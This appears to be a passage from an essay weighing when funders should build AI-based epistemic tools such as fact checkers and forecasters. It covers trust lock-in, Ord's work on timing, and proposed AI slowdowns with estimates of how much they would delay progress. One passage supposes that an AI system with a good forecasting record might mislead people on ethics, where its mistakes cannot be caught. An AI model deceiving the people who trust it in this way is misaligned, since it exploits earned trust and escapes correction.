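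In the effort model, for the doubling field from earlier with a power of 0.5, $10 million brought the tool forward by 32 days if the donor spent it at once and by 11 days if the donor spent it just before the tool arrived. If the money had first grown tenfold, the late gift would gain nearly four months by the same rule, although the rule overstates the effect of such a large sum. Considering time gained alone, waiting would then be the better choice unless other people's spending grew more than a hundredfold in the meantime. Manifund's objection would therefore reverse the conclusion only if other donors became very much richer or more generous.

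A tool that arrives after the danger may be worthless, and waiting makes that more likely. Suppose a team could build a tool by hand in 12 months, or wait until month 24 for AI systems that could build it in one month. If the danger is equally likely to come in any month over the next five years, there is a 22% chance it comes in the 13 months between month 12 and month 25. If the danger can't come until those AI systems exist, and is equally likely to come in any of the 36 months after that, the chance is only 3%.

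Whether to wait therefore depends largely on whether the danger needs AI as good as the AI that would build the tool. MacAskill and Moorhouse list some dangers that may not need AI that good. AI might disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to govern the disruption well. A group might seize power in a country with only moderately advanced AI, and would then control whatever came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to put off other problems, such as the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, because these will probably arise late.

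*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) separates several effects that make work more valuable early or late. People can't see far ahead, so detailed work on a distant problem is likely to be misdirected, which favours waiting. Other effects favour starting early. It is easier to choose a good direction at the start than to change course later, and improving one's own skills or recruiting others first makes all later work more productive. Serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another, also matters. If experts must check an archive in three rounds and each round takes a year, extra money in the third year won't speed up the work.

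Ord was writing about decades, but the distinctions still help in choosing between projects that may have only a few years. A funder could reasonably save money for software and spend now on people and slow processes. Jeff Kaufman argued in a May 2026 post, carried by the EA Forum Podcast, that many people who have profited from AI will probably start giving soon, and that money spent now can help organisations prepare to use those donations well.

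Forethought also warns against waiting until strong epistemic tools are trivially cheap, because the order in which capabilities arrive may matter a lot. It does not say how much a funder should pay to avoid the wait. The ordering model suggests that avoiding it could be worth a lot for a tool that would arrive at about the same time as the danger it is meant to counter, and very little for most other tools.

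### When early trust is hard to undo

An early tool also affects which tools people use afterwards. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for the bad version of this, in which many people rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and have trouble leaving. Someone might build a tool that looks neutral but serves an agenda. More probably, the owner of a popular but mediocre tool would have a commercial reason to make it recommend itself over rivals.

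Being early helps if the early tool is good. Suppose a careful group and a careless company are both building a fact checker. The company's tool will be bad, and whoever finishes first will win the public's trust for the whole period. The careful group has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its tool has a 90% chance of being good, so the public ends up with a good tool 36% of the time. If the group speeds up by three months, its chance of finishing first rises to 50%, assuming the same 12-month standard deviation. But if hurrying lowers the chance that its tool is good to 70%, the public gets a good tool only 35% of the time, slightly less often than without the extra speed.

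Forethought favours moving early despite this risk, and worries that the people most concerned about lock-in will leave the race to others. That worry is a good reason for careful groups to move faster if they can do so without lowering their standards. It is a weaker reason to speed up the whole field, because doing so doesn't change who finishes first.

People may also trust a good tool more readily if it arrives early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, as AI gets better at arguing for any position, people may become stubborn and suspicious of arguments, even accurate ones. A fact checker that earned its reputation before then might keep it, but people might never seriously consider an equally accurate one released afterwards. Building a reputation takes time, because a forecaster has no track record until the events it predicted have happened, and fast AI progress would leave fewer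 months for this.

It isn't clear what people would be trusting, though, because if a company rebuilds its forecaster on a new model every month, last year's record was earned by a different system. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who trust an AI system on questions they can check might come to trust it on controversial questions too. This could help good advice spread, but it could also let a system with a good forecasting record mislead people about ethics, where nobody can catch its mistakes. Forethought wants outsiders to be able to audit how tools work and how they behave. It may be better to invest early in independent auditors with a long record than in any one tool, because people could carry their trust in the auditor over to the next tool.

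### Speeding up tools or slowing down dangers

In the ordering model, a month gained on the tool is worth the same as a month's delay to the danger. Amodei, proposing a slowdown in September 2026, wrote that if it gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and they used that time well, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A year or two is much longer than most tool builders hope to gain. At today's speed, if the danger is delayed but the tool is not, a one-year delay has a 34% chance of changing the order and a two-year delay has a 48% chance, compared with 10% for gaining three months on the tool.

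However, if a general slowdown delayed general AI models by a year, most tools built on them would also arrive up to a year later, so the gap between the danger and the tools would hardly change. But people could finish more human-paced work beforehand. A ministry would get another year to train its staff, and a forecaster would get another year of scored predictions. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about making advanced AI safe. An extra year is likewise worth little to an institution that wouldn't use it to prepare.

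His November proposal is narrower, and it might not delay tools much. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future models. The rule would still let the company use the new model to build a fact checker or a forecaster during the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The table gives his median estimates, which he stresses are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumed it would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement to an AI model.

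| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He also estimated that delaying the first stage of training one model by six weeks, while other research continued, would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if six more generations of models separate us from losing control of AI, six waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days. He thinks this is so little that Anthropic should instead abandon the project of building superintelligent AI.

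In the fast world, where the standard deviation is three months, these delays are worth more than they look. Suppose a danger arrives with the full automation of AI research, and a tool's date doesn't move. The two-month delay has a 25% chance of changing which comes first, and the two-week delay has about a 6% chance. A scaffold that gives a three-month lead today would give only a three-week lead in this world, and so a 10% chance. The two-month delay would therefore do roughly two and a half times as much as the scaffold.

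A disadvantage of delay is that other people have to agree to it. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei doesn't want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, and he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

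In its appendices, Forethought gives a general reason to expect such resistance. If one developer gives up on a technology, another may take over, and many people have legitimate reasons for wanting it. Someone who speeds up a useful tool faces little opposition.

A funder could compare speeding up a tool with supporting a campaign to delay a danger by estimating how much the support would raise the chance of a delay. At today's speed of AI progress, getting one tool three months earlier has a 10% chance of changing whether it arrives before the danger, and delaying the danger by a year has a 34% chance. Supporting the campaign therefore does more good if it raises the chance of a year's delay by more than 29 percentage points, which hardly any campaign could do. But a delay might apply to many dangers at once. If it applied to ten equally serious dangers, each needing its own tool, an increase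 of three percentage points would be enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that starting the fastest part of the process sooner is another way to slow it. If researchers make AI software more efficient now, there will be less left to improve when AI systems take over the research, so progress should be less abrupt at its peak. This would give people more time with good AI advice before the hardest decisions. But it also means deliberately advancing AI in general, the drawback that made RLHF so hard to judge. And it works only if there is a limit to how much the software can improve and researchers make a fair share of those improvements in time.

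Lifland thinks all of these measures are too small. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree on a slowdown. Getting a forecasting tool three months sooner can't replace years of safety research. But such an agreement might become possible if each country had a tool to check that the other was keeping its promises, and getting that tool a few months sooner could be worth far more than a few months of extra time.
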